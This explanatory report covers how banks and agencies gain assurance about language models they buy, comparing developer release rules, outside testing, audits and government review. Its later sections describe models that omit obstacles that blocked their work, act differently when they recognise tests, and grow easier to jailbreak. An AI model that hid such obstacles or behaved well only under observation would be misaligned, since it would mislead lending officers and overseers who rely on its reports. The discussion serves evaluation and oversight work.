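# Assurance of language models sold to banks and government agencies: developer, external and customer testing

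## Who checks a language model before a bank or agency uses it

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters or code. Most banks and government agencies buy access to a model from its developer, the company that trains and sells it, and build it into a service of their own, such as an assistant that finds the right mortgage rule for a call-centre worker. The application is that whole service, including the model, its instructions, the data and tools that staff connect to it, its filters, and the people who check its output. The bank or agency is the customer and is responsible for what the application does.

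Several parties examine the model or the application before launch, and none of them sees all of it. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in its own tests, but seldom knows in detail how a particular customer will use it. The customer knows the use but cannot look inside the model. Confidence has to come from the combined checks of parties with different information and interests, and it depends heavily on how much the customer's own testing adds to what the developer has already shown.

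### Assurance, evaluation, audit and certification

In *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), an account of a conference run by ICAEW, the body for England's chartered accountants, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute says that AI assurance has no fixed definition. Here it means evidence and argument that give someone justified confidence that a company has reduced risks as it claims. The *Orange Book*, the UK government's guide to risk management for departments, defines assurance similarly and adds that confidence falls when people doubt the information or the process behind it.

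Evaluation is a narrower term, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. If bank staff ask the assistant 300 mortgage questions and count the wrong answers, they have evaluated it.

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, activities and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. Suppose a developer states that it red-teams every model before release, meaning that testers deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm. An auditor would check the files for the last few releases to see whether and when the tests took place, and what the developer did about the results.

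DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from Britain's technology ministry, defines certification as a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service, organisation or person has met an objective standard. For example, the British Standards Institution certifies organisations against ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, as one of its managers explained at the ICAEW conference. Such a certificate is evidence about management, but it does not show that the mortgage assistant gives right answers. In accreditation, a national body checks that the certifiers are competent.

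Assurance is confidence that the risk of using a language model is acceptable. The bank's head of risk may or may not have it after reading the error count, the audit report and the certificate, along with an argument for why together they show that the risk is acceptable.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, defence and the car industry have relied on safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The classic definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". When a bank uses a language model, the application and the environment are the bank's own, so the developer cannot finish the safety case alone.

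*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence is a trustworthy record of fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

A worked example comes from government purchasing, where two officials normally score each supplier's bid independently and then settle any differences. A pilot replaced one official with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring criteria.

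- **Claim:** the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.
- **Evidence:** in a trial on 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the model.
- **Argument:** no bid has a single correct score, so the fair test is a comparison with the process that government already accepts, within a tolerance of 5%.

Setting out the case this way lets critics see its weaknesses even if they accept every measurement. The two percentages measure agreement, and two reviewers can agree on a bad score. They are more relevant to reliability than to safety or fairness, which need separate evidence. The tolerance is also looser than the human baseline, so a process noticeably less consistent than the old one would have passed.

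For the most capable models in general use, reviewers have no complete safety case to challenge. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the UK's AI Security Institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, say that researchers do not yet know how to write full and correct ones. The open problems they list include how to word the top-level claim and how far evaluation results generalise. A safety case is easier to make for a narrow application such as tender scoring, because the claim covers one task and a comparison is available.

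### What each party sees and wants

The developer has the training records, the unreleased versions and the full results of its own tests, but it also has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest because the company judges whether its own system is too risky to release while pursuing capability, speed and market position, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early.

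A model may reach the customer through a cloud host, which runs it on its own computers, and an integrator, a contractor that assembles the application. The host can see its servers and whatever logs the contract lets it keep, while the integrator can see the instructions and connections it builds. Neither normally knows how the developer trained the model, and both earn money when the project goes ahead.

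Outside testers, such as security firms, non-profit research groups and government institutes, are independent but depend on others for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the tester publishes. Testers who hope to be invited back have some reason to soften their criticism.

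Auditors want to be accurate and to be known for it, but the company under audit often pays them. Brundage and colleagues want the field to look urgently for payment models that reduce this dependence. Assurance firms also told the UK government that they cannot get enough information about the systems they assess, according to its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Some clients fear exposing commercial secrets, and some do not know what an assessor needs. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, had already warned in 2021 that the inputs and operations of AI systems are not always visible to those who oversee them.

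Only the customer can see the exact task, the real documents, the people who will use the service and the consequences of a wrong answer. Szpruch told the ICAEW conference that no one can evaluate a system without absolute clarity about its use, and described the evaluations in OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, as useful first steps but very generic. The customer wants a working service, usually soon, and a record of reasonable care in case something goes wrong. Wanting to launch quickly gives the customer a conflict of interest too, which is one reason banks separate the people who build a system from those who approve it.

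Regulators and government inspectors want to protect depositors, citizens or public money. They can demand a lot from the banks and agencies they oversee, but they may have no power over the developer, and they rarely examine an application as closely as the people who built it do.

### Three ways to deliver a model, and who can watch its use

Who can observe a language model in use depends on how it is delivered to the customer. The safety framework of Cohere, a developer that sells mainly to businesses, covers the main delivery arrangements.

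With a developer's API (application programming interface), the customer's software sends each request over the internet to the developer's servers, which return an answer. Cohere checks the requests it can see for malicious ones and cuts off accounts that abuse the system. How much a developer may log or read depends on the contract.

In a private cloud, the model runs in a walled-off part of a cloud provider's data centre that the customer controls. Cohere ships the model for this purpose in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The customer can also install the model on its own machines on site. In these fully private deployments, Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computing environment, so it can't see what users type or what the model replies. In an intermediate arrangement, a cloud company runs the model as a managed service. Cohere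 requires the customer to take responsibility for suitable monitoring in this arrangement, as it does in private deployments.

When a bank deploys a model privately to protect account data, it loses monitoring by the developer, who might have recognised an attack from seeing it elsewhere. If nobody at the bank reads the logs, nobody does, and the developer learns of a failure only if the bank reports it. Many of Cohere's customers start on the API and move to private deployment later, so the developer may monitor the trial but not the launched service.

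Private deployment also weakens the developer's own argument. Cohere rates the chance that someone will use its model to write malware as low in business settings, because businesses typically control how staff use internal systems. This is an assumption of use, a condition the developer's argument relies on but only the customer can meet. Cohere cannot observe whether a customer with a private deployment has these controls.

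### Why banks and agencies already had layers

Banks had layered checks long before language models. A bank lends out other people's money, and trouble at a large one can spread to the rest. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, starts from that danger and places the interests of a retail bank's depositors above those of its shareholders. It then divides responsibility for risk into three lines of defence:

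1. The business line owns the risks it takes. For the mortgage assistant, that is the lending department.
2. The risk management and compliance functions, independent of the business line, measure and monitor those risks. They would review the lending department's tests and could run their own.
3. Internal audit gives the board assurance that the whole arrangement works and that staff follow it consistently.

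The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, is separate from all three. Good internal checks matter to supervisors because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision accepts that sound governance may let them rely more on a bank's own processes.

The Three Lines Model is not specific to banking. The *Statements of Position* of the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, include a version refreshed in July 2026 and written mainly for boards. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that, under this version, internal audit keeps its independence by reporting to the board and making no management decisions.

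British departments follow the same pattern. Outside a department's three lines, the UK government lists the National Audit Office, expert reviews of major projects, independent inspectorates and certification against ISO standards as sources of assurance. In the United States, external assurance comes largely from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general attached to individual agencies. The Niskanen Center's *Oversight is good news for state capacity* notes that agencies are expected to act on these watchdogs' recommendations but have no statutory duty to do so.

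A bigger weakness is that audits happen after the fact. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, cites a March 2026 audit that found more than $4 million in overpayments to a Medicare contractor from 2018 and 2019, which taxpayers will probably never recover. Such oversight can punish a bad launch or correct a service in use, but it cannot replace a test before the service opens. Audits also tend to focus on compliance with procedure, and an agency can follow every step and still have an assistant that misinforms the public. Inspectors' evaluations more often look at outcomes.

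Rules for models in banks and for AI in agencies add to this older structure. Internal audit, the third line, is standard in finance and the public sector, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that assurance at the leading AI developers extended beyond specific technical claims to company-wide governance. So a bank with three working lines may be buying from a company that has no equivalent of the third.

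The bank's lines of defense also developed around risks that its own staff could inspect, but here the main component, the language model, belongs to someone else. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. They add that an audit of the developer does not remove the need to assess each high-risk use.

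### The layers side by side

What is checked matters as much as who checks it. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because models and attacks on them change quickly, and findings about governance to last longest. The table shows the usual arrangement, though a small agency may combine some checks and some developers skip others.

| Who checks | When | Object of the check | For whom |
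|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own evaluators and red team | During training and before release | Model | The person or body that decides on release; customers see a summary |
| Outside tester | Before some major releases, sometimes afterwards | Model | The developer, and the public where the developer agrees to publish |
| Outside penetration tester, who makes authorised attempts to break in | Before significant releases | Software container and the model inside it | The developer, and customers who run the model privately |
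| Auditor or certification body | At intervals | Developer's organisation and its controls | Customers, investors and regulators |
| Customer's business owner, often with an integrator | Before launch and during use | Application | The manager who answers for the service |
| Customer's risk and compliance functions | Before launch and at later reviews | Application, including the model in that use | Senior management and the board |
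| Customer's internal audit | On a plan based on risk, often after launch | Customer's organisation: whether its other checks work | The board |
| Bank supervisor, inspector general or national audit office | Usually after launch | Customer's organisation, sometimes a single application | Depositors, the legislature and the public |

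## The developer's own tests and the decision to release

Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework describes how the company decides whether to release a language model. Cohere (2025) announced the framework in February 2025, partly to meet commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In December 2026, Cohere's website still described the document as the first published version.

### Harms rated in context

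Cohere separates malicious use of a model from harmful output in ordinary use. It then estimates how likely and how severe particular harms would be in a business setting, and gives four examples.

| Harm | Example | Malicious? | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | No | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | No | Medium to high | Medium to high |
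| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Yes | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Yes | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates the résumé case high on both counts because a large body of research documents this kind of discrimination and the victim could lose a job. It rates the two malicious cases low for likelihood because it assumes that workplace controls are in place. Cohere accepts that the same models would carry different risks in a consumer chatbot.

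Cohere considers harms in the context of a type of use, not a particular bank's use. If a mortgage assistant misquoted a lending rule, the mistake would fall under Cohere's broader category of harmful inaccuracy, but the table gives no rating for that error. The ratings are also expressed in words, without failure rates to support them. Cohere does not connect them to its release rule, so a harm that rates high on both counts does not have to pass a stricter test than one that rates low.

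### From training to the Chief Scientist's decision

Cohere tests its models throughout training and adjusts the training data and algorithms in response. It wants a model to avoid harmful output in every language its customers work in, to obey the guardrails they choose, and to refuse as few harmless requests as possible. Customers set the guardrails by choosing a "Safety Mode". An educational publisher might choose "contextual" so that the model will discuss violent historical events, while a large employer might choose "strict" to rule out profanity and violence. Refusals can be unfair as well as inconvenient. For example, a model that declines to summarise résumés more often when they are written in languages other than English puts those applicants at a disadvantage.

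In one exercise, Cohere's red team reworded the model's safety instructions to find cases where it stopped following them. Cohere turned the resulting data into an evaluation and ran it on later versions of the model.

This cycle of testing and adjustment improves the model but makes the test scores weaker evidence. If engineers change the training data until a score improves, the score partly measures how well they have fitted the model to that test. A final evaluation is more convincing when it contains prompts the training team has never seen. Cohere's framework does not mention this precaution.

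When a model is nearly ready, Cohere's modelling organisation runs a comprehensive final evaluation of performance and safety. Cohere also runs public benchmarks such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text, and publishes the results. Outside specialists run penetration tests before major releases. The Chief Scientist then decides whether the product is safe, secure and ready, under authority delegated by the CEO.

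Cohere's Chief Scientist decides whether to release a model, so it is clear who is accountable. But the people who build the model also produce the main evidence for that decision. In a bank's terms, the first line of defence is approving its own work. Cohere does not describe a risk officer or committee whose agreement the Chief Scientist needs.

### What the release rule can detect

Cohere's bright line for considering a model safe to launch is that its tests "demonstrate no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". The rule has a sensible basis, since customers have already used the previous version. If it caused little trouble, a new version that performs at least as well on the same work should also cause little.

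However, Cohere does not define "significant" or state how many prompts it uses, and the answer depends heavily on both. The figures below are illustrative, calculated with the standard normal approximation, and do not describe Cohere's tests.

Suppose a developer gives each version its own random set of 1,000 prompts. The old version fails on 2% of such prompts and the new one on 3%, so harmful failures have risen by half. The developer applies a one-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the old version failed 20 times, the new one must fail at least 32 times to count as significantly worse, but on average it will fail only 30 times. The developer would detect the decline about 42% of the time and otherwise release the worse model after finding no significant difference.

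Small declines can then accumulate, because each new version becomes the standard for the next. Suppose the failure rate rises by half a percentage point at each of four releases, from 2% to 4%. The chance of detecting each increase is between 15% and 19%. If the developer draws fresh prompts for every comparison, there is a 49% chance that all four releases pass, even though the last model fails twice as often as the original.

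Larger test sets make it easier to tell whether a new version fails more often than the old one, and so does giving both versions the same prompts. In a paired test, only prompts on which one version succeeds and the other fails contribute to the difference in failures. Suppose that, out of 1,000 shared prompts, both versions fail on 15, only the old version fails on another 5, and only the new version fails on another 15. The failure rates are still 2% and 3%, but the comparison contains less noise than it would with separate sets of prompts.

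| Test design | Chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 separate prompts for each version | 42% |
| The same 1,000 prompts for both versions, with the overlap described above | 72% |
| 3,000 separate prompts for each version | 80% |
| 5,000 separate prompts for each version | 94% |

Testing both versions on the same prompts has almost no benefit if they fail on entirely different ones. Reusing a prompt set also gives engineers more opportunity to train the model to do well on it, so some prompts should stay hidden from them.

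To catch accumulated decline, the developer needs a fixed baseline instead. It can compare each new model with an earlier version that someone judged acceptable on its merits, or set a maximum failure rate for every release. In the four-release example, comparing the last model with the first would reveal the decline about 84% of the time, even if each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 prompts.

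A non-significant result does not prove that a new version is safe. Even if both versions failed on exactly 20 of their 1,000 prompts, the true failure rate could still have risen by about one percentage point. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that any rise is smaller than a stated margin. With a margin of half a point and an 80% chance of passing a model that is no worse, the developer would need roughly 9,700 separate prompts per version. Testing on that scale is feasible where software can mark the answers but expensive where experts must read them.

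Averages can also hide a serious local failure. If a developer divides 1,000 prompts equally among ten languages, the failure rate in one language could rise from 2% to 10% while the overall rate rises only to 2.8%. The simple test would detect that change about a third of the time. Checking every language and type of harm separately solves this problem but creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one will flag an unchanged model is 64%. Staff who see many false alarms may begin to explain away real ones, so the developer needs to decide before testing how it will handle alarms.

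More precise testing would still leave the rule without an absolute standard. If the first version was poor, an equally poor successor passes.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Cohere's framework is one of twelve policies surveyed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Many of the other policies depend on capability thresholds, the points at which a model could help cause severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a policy should work. The company decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign that a model is becoming dangerous and specifies how effective its safeguards must be once a model shows that sign. If the safeguards fall short, the company pauses development or deployment.

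OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In November 2026, OpenAI found that two of its models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, had both reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, according to its safety report as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI released both with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

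A model that has improved at everything passes under Cohere's rule, but a threshold policy may block its release because of that improvement.

Cohere argues for leaving thresholds out. It addresses only risks that are known, measurable or observable today, and considers research on catastrophic risks too immature to support a release decision. It says that studies of biological risk look at access to information but ignore the other steps an attacker would need to take, and that they don't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. If a model gives an attacker nothing beyond what a search engine offers, a high score on a biology test is weak evidence of added danger.

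By contrast, Stelling and colleagues argue that a company may act too late if it waits until a severe harm is observable. Industries such as aviation learned gradually from accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from the first one. Capabilities may also appear suddenly, before adequate safeguards exist. A model might conceal what it can do during a test, and competition may push companies to release early.

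Cohere's approach suits harms such as discriminatory summaries and insecure code, which occur often and usually on a small scale before a large one. Rare and severe harms do not provide the same early evidence. Cohere's objection to weak studies is a good reason to improve them, but not to leave the risk out of the release decision. Its argument is also dated. In 2025 it gave autonomous research as an example of a capability that others merely speculated might bring severe risk, but OpenAI now reports a high capability for AI self-improvement in a product on sale. This shows that developers can measure some of these capabilities, though it is not evidence of harm.

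Ordinary errors are the more pressing concern for a mortgage assistant, and a bank can learn almost nothing about them from capability thresholds. A bank that lets a model run code or operate its internal systems has more reason to care how good the model is at attacking computers.

### How the companies' frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve published frameworks with practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) and supported the scores with quotations and reasons. One researcher initially scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for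 consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 51%, which means that much of the shortfall was in commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

| | Cohere | Median | Highest company score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% |
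| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 12% | 21% | 41% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% |

Cohere ranked last partly because the criteria come largely from a framework for managing catastrophic risk, a focus Cohere had rejected. A group that included three of the study's authors had proposed that framework earlier. Cohere did lead all twelve companies on one criterion, setting priorities by likelihood and severity, because of the ratings in its harm table.

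But several of Cohere's low marks have nothing to do with the dispute over catastrophic risk. It scored 10% for its protocol for deciding whether to proceed, while most companies scored at least 50%. It scored zero for structured risk reporting to senior management and the board. A company concerned only with discrimination and insecure code would still need the protocol and the reporting.

The study measures what companies commit to in writing, not how safe their models are, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

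The companies with capability thresholds had not solved the measurement problem either. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. Such a limit would provide the fixed baseline that Cohere's rule lacks.

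Some threshold policies also use relative standards. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy had a comparable clause. These clauses can let standards slip as one company follows another, much as Cohere's rule can let them slip between versions.

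### Tests of workplace behaviour

Banks and agencies increasingly want models that can act as well as answer questions, for instance by searching files, updating records or sending messages. OpenAI now publishes tests that resemble this work more closely than question benchmarks do. While training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI tested it in difficult business scenarios where it might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

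These reductions are relevant to a bank but incomplete without the underlying failure rates. An 89% reduction could take failures from 50% to 5.5%, or from 1% to about 0.1%, and the bank would want to know which before giving the model access to customer records. OpenAI also designed the test and chose the competitor.

OpenAI also simulated its internal coding tasks and found the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as with its previous model. Less serious misbehaviour was about as common as before. However, a model's behaviour on coding tasks at an AI company is a limited guide to its behaviour on casework at a benefits agency.

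Other tests check whether a model is honest about its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception in coding tasks and behaviour when a search tool is broken. By October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) included a test called "Blocker Deception", and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) included it again in November.

In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For a bank, this failure can matter more than an obvious mistake. If an assistant reports that it has checked a loan application but does not mention that it could not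 open the income statement, the lending officer has no reason to look again.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but a bank that builds its own assistant on the same model would have to write similar instructions and test whether they work.

The new models had also become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted how they respond to high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting the problem plainly but considers it only partly fixed. The episode shows why a strict no-regression rule is hard to apply. A new model may be better at most tasks and worse at a few, and somebody has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable. OpenAI released the models and disclosed the declines, so customers could weigh those declines for their own use.

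All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in actual use, and that assumption is becoming less reliable. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra showed much more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded from this that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

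A model's ability to recognise tests could undermine regression tests in particular. Suppose an old version recognises half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 4% of the time in the rest. Its measured failure rate is 2%. A new version recognises 90% of the tests and misbehaves 8% of the time in the rest, so its measured rate is 0.8%. The measured rate has more than halved, while the failure rate in real use has doubled. Testing with more prompts would make the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion. Mowshowitz similarly argues of the November models that if tests become more misleading and the work becomes harder, a similar score means that safety is falling behind.

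### What internal audit would add

Even with better tests, someone has to check that the company runs them properly and acts on the results. In a bank, internal audit does this. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitment to such a function among the twelve AI companies. Seven scored zero, including Cohere, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under corporate governance procedures that include independent internal audit. It is unclear whether those auditors examine the AI risks themselves or only compliance with procedure.

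At a company with a rule like Cohere's, internal auditors could check whether the final evaluation came before the decision to release in each of the last ten releases. They could also check whether staff defined a "significant" regression before seeing the results, and whether staff fixed each decline or recorded why they accepted it. Finally, they could have someone outside the modelling team test the current model against one from several releases ago, because a decline may be visible only across several releases, and staff could miss it even if they handled each release properly.

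It matters that internal audit reports directly to the board, because directors otherwise hear about safety mainly from the executives who want to release the product. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse a decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group also makes recommendations, but the leaders may decide without it. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight and zero for internal audit. OpenAI's framework does not commit the company to giving directors an independent check on whether the reports they receive are complete.

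Internal auditors would need enough technical skill to question an evaluation, or a budget to hire people who have it. Auditors who checked only that staff completed each step would approve a carefully documented test that used far too few prompts. Internal auditors are also the developer's employees and report to its board, so a bank buying the model would normally learn what they found only if the developer chose to disclose it.

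## Outside testers and auditors

A bank seldom learns what a developer's own auditors find, so checks by people outside the company may be more useful to it. But outsiders can examine only what the developer agrees to show them. A report by a tester who had two months and access to the training records can be much more valuable than one that reaches the same conclusion after a week with a public account.

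### Choosing the terms of a test

Whoever commissions an outside test, usually the developer, has to decide what the testers will examine. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with people who sell AI assurance, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that a "clean description of the target of evaluation is noticeably absent" from current practice. Clients use the term "AI audit" for different kinds of work, such as a review of governance or a search for biased results. A usable contract names the model version, the active safeguards, the form in which customers will receive the model, and the harms to look for. If the developer's filters run on its own servers, a test of the filtered API is weak evidence about the unfiltered model that a bank installs on its own machines.

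How well testers can explain a result depends on what they can access. With an ordinary account, a tester who fails to obtain malware can't tell whether the model is unable to write it or a filter blocked the answer. Testers can find out if they are allowed to switch the filters off. The model's written reasoning and training records may also help show whether it behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets, which gives the developer a reason to limit it.

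Testing should happen when the model is nearly final but can still change. If engineers keep training the model afterwards, the results apply to a version that customers won't receive. One compromise is to test a near-final version and then repeat the failed cases on the version sold.

The length of access matters as much as the date. Suppose a tester finds a certain weakness on average once per 100 hours of work. If discoveries come at random, a tester with 40 hours has a 33% chance of finding it, and a tester with 200 hours has an 86% chance.

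The developer normally pays the outside testers. It can reduce some of the pressure on them by agreeing to a fixed fee that is due whatever they find, but it still decides whom to hire next time.

A developer that controls which test results are published can hide serious flaws. For example, if it hires three firms that work independently, each with an even chance of finding a serious flaw, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one will miss it. The developer can then publish only that firm's report. A better contract lets testers publish their findings once the developer has had time to make repairs, limits what the developer may remove, and requires the developer to disclose every test it commissions.

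The developer should also name a person to act on each finding, set a deadline, and decide before the test which kinds of finding will stop the release. The testers then need to check each fix, because it can fail or break something else.

### Penetration tests of software containers

Cohere commissions an independent penetration test before each significant release, covering both the model and the container in which it ships to private customers. In such a test, the developer and the tester first agree on which systems the tester may attack. The tester then lists the software components in the container, looks for outdated parts and excessive permissions, and tries to exploit any it finds. The tester might try to copy the model, reach the computer that runs the container, or make the container contact an outside address. The tester then ranks the findings by severity, the developer patches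 the software, and the tester tries again.

This test is useful to a bank that runs the model privately, because the bank will install the same kind of container inside its own defences. Cohere's framework describes the practice but gives no results. It omits how long the tests last, how many flaws the testers find, and whether a finding has ever delayed a release. The bank should ask for the test summary for the version it is about to install, including any flaws that Cohere decided not to fix.

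Even a long list of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain. Two testers working separately can provide a rough estimate, at twice the cost of one. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws, so a reasonable guess is that the second tester's 10 are half of all the flaws, for a total of 20. Between them the testers found 16, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and both testers are likely to miss the hardest ones.

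A clean security test result goes out of date when researchers discover a new weakness in one of the container's components. Cohere updates its containers with security fixes and supplies new ones when customers report problems, but it can't access private deployments, so the bank must make sure the updates are installed. The model may also misquote lending rules even if its container is secure.

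### Red teaming by outside specialists

Cohere runs red-team exercises during development and after launch, using realistic tasks. It says outsiders may take part, and names the US standards institute NIST and the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence. Because Cohere does not promise that outsiders will join every exercise, a bank needs to ask who tested the model it is buying.

Much of the work is designing the test. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence PBC, told Fathom that she and the client agree on what a good result would be, what to measure and who should take part before she picks a method. One client in the car industry worried that an AI system would distract drivers. No existing benchmark covered that, so her firm had to turn the worry into a test. Someone testing a mortgage assistant would similarly have to break "misleads borrowers" down into specific failures,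 such as quoting a rate to a caller who does not qualify for it.

Agents, models that carry out a series of actions, are harder to test. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says that unless the client has already built a way to repeat a test, an outside auditor can at best red-team the agent or test its components one at a time and judge the whole agent from those results. That judgement can miss errors that arise when the components work together. For example, an assistant might read the right income statement and calculate the right loan, then update the wrong customer's record.

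Apollo Research recently did early testing of GPT-6 Astra and warned that the model's awareness of being tested made the results less reliable. The warning did not stop the release, but it became public, and a customer could learn more from it than from the test score.

Red-team results need careful interpretation even when the model does not recognise the test. If specialists make 300 independent attempts of one kind and all fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate of such attempts is below about 1%. But if the rate is 1%, an attacker who can try 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A bank can reduce that chance by limiting repeated attempts and having staff read the logs. The developer's red team can't do this for the bank, so its results support a claim of safety only in combination with the customer's own controls.

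### Government testing before release

Government testers can examine a model without depending on its developer for fees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models for security testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, according to the law firm Taft's bulletin *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CAISI also published some of its findings, so a bank deciding whether to install an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek could read about security weaknesses CAISI found in DeepSeek's models.

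An executive order changed the arrangements in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

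In a letter that month, Senator Budd responded to press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, partly because industries across the economy are adopting AI.

Government review appears to have narrowed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for about twelve days. OpenAI showed officials its launch plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it then released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Neither OpenAI nor the government published a test score or described a flaw that had to be fixed.

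The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market, and they stayed off for nearly three weeks. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and the order does leave participation to the companies. Still, a developer that had seen a competitor's models forced off the market would have found the government's request hard to refuse. The episode also matters to banks, because an application built on one model stops working if that model is suddenly withdrawn.

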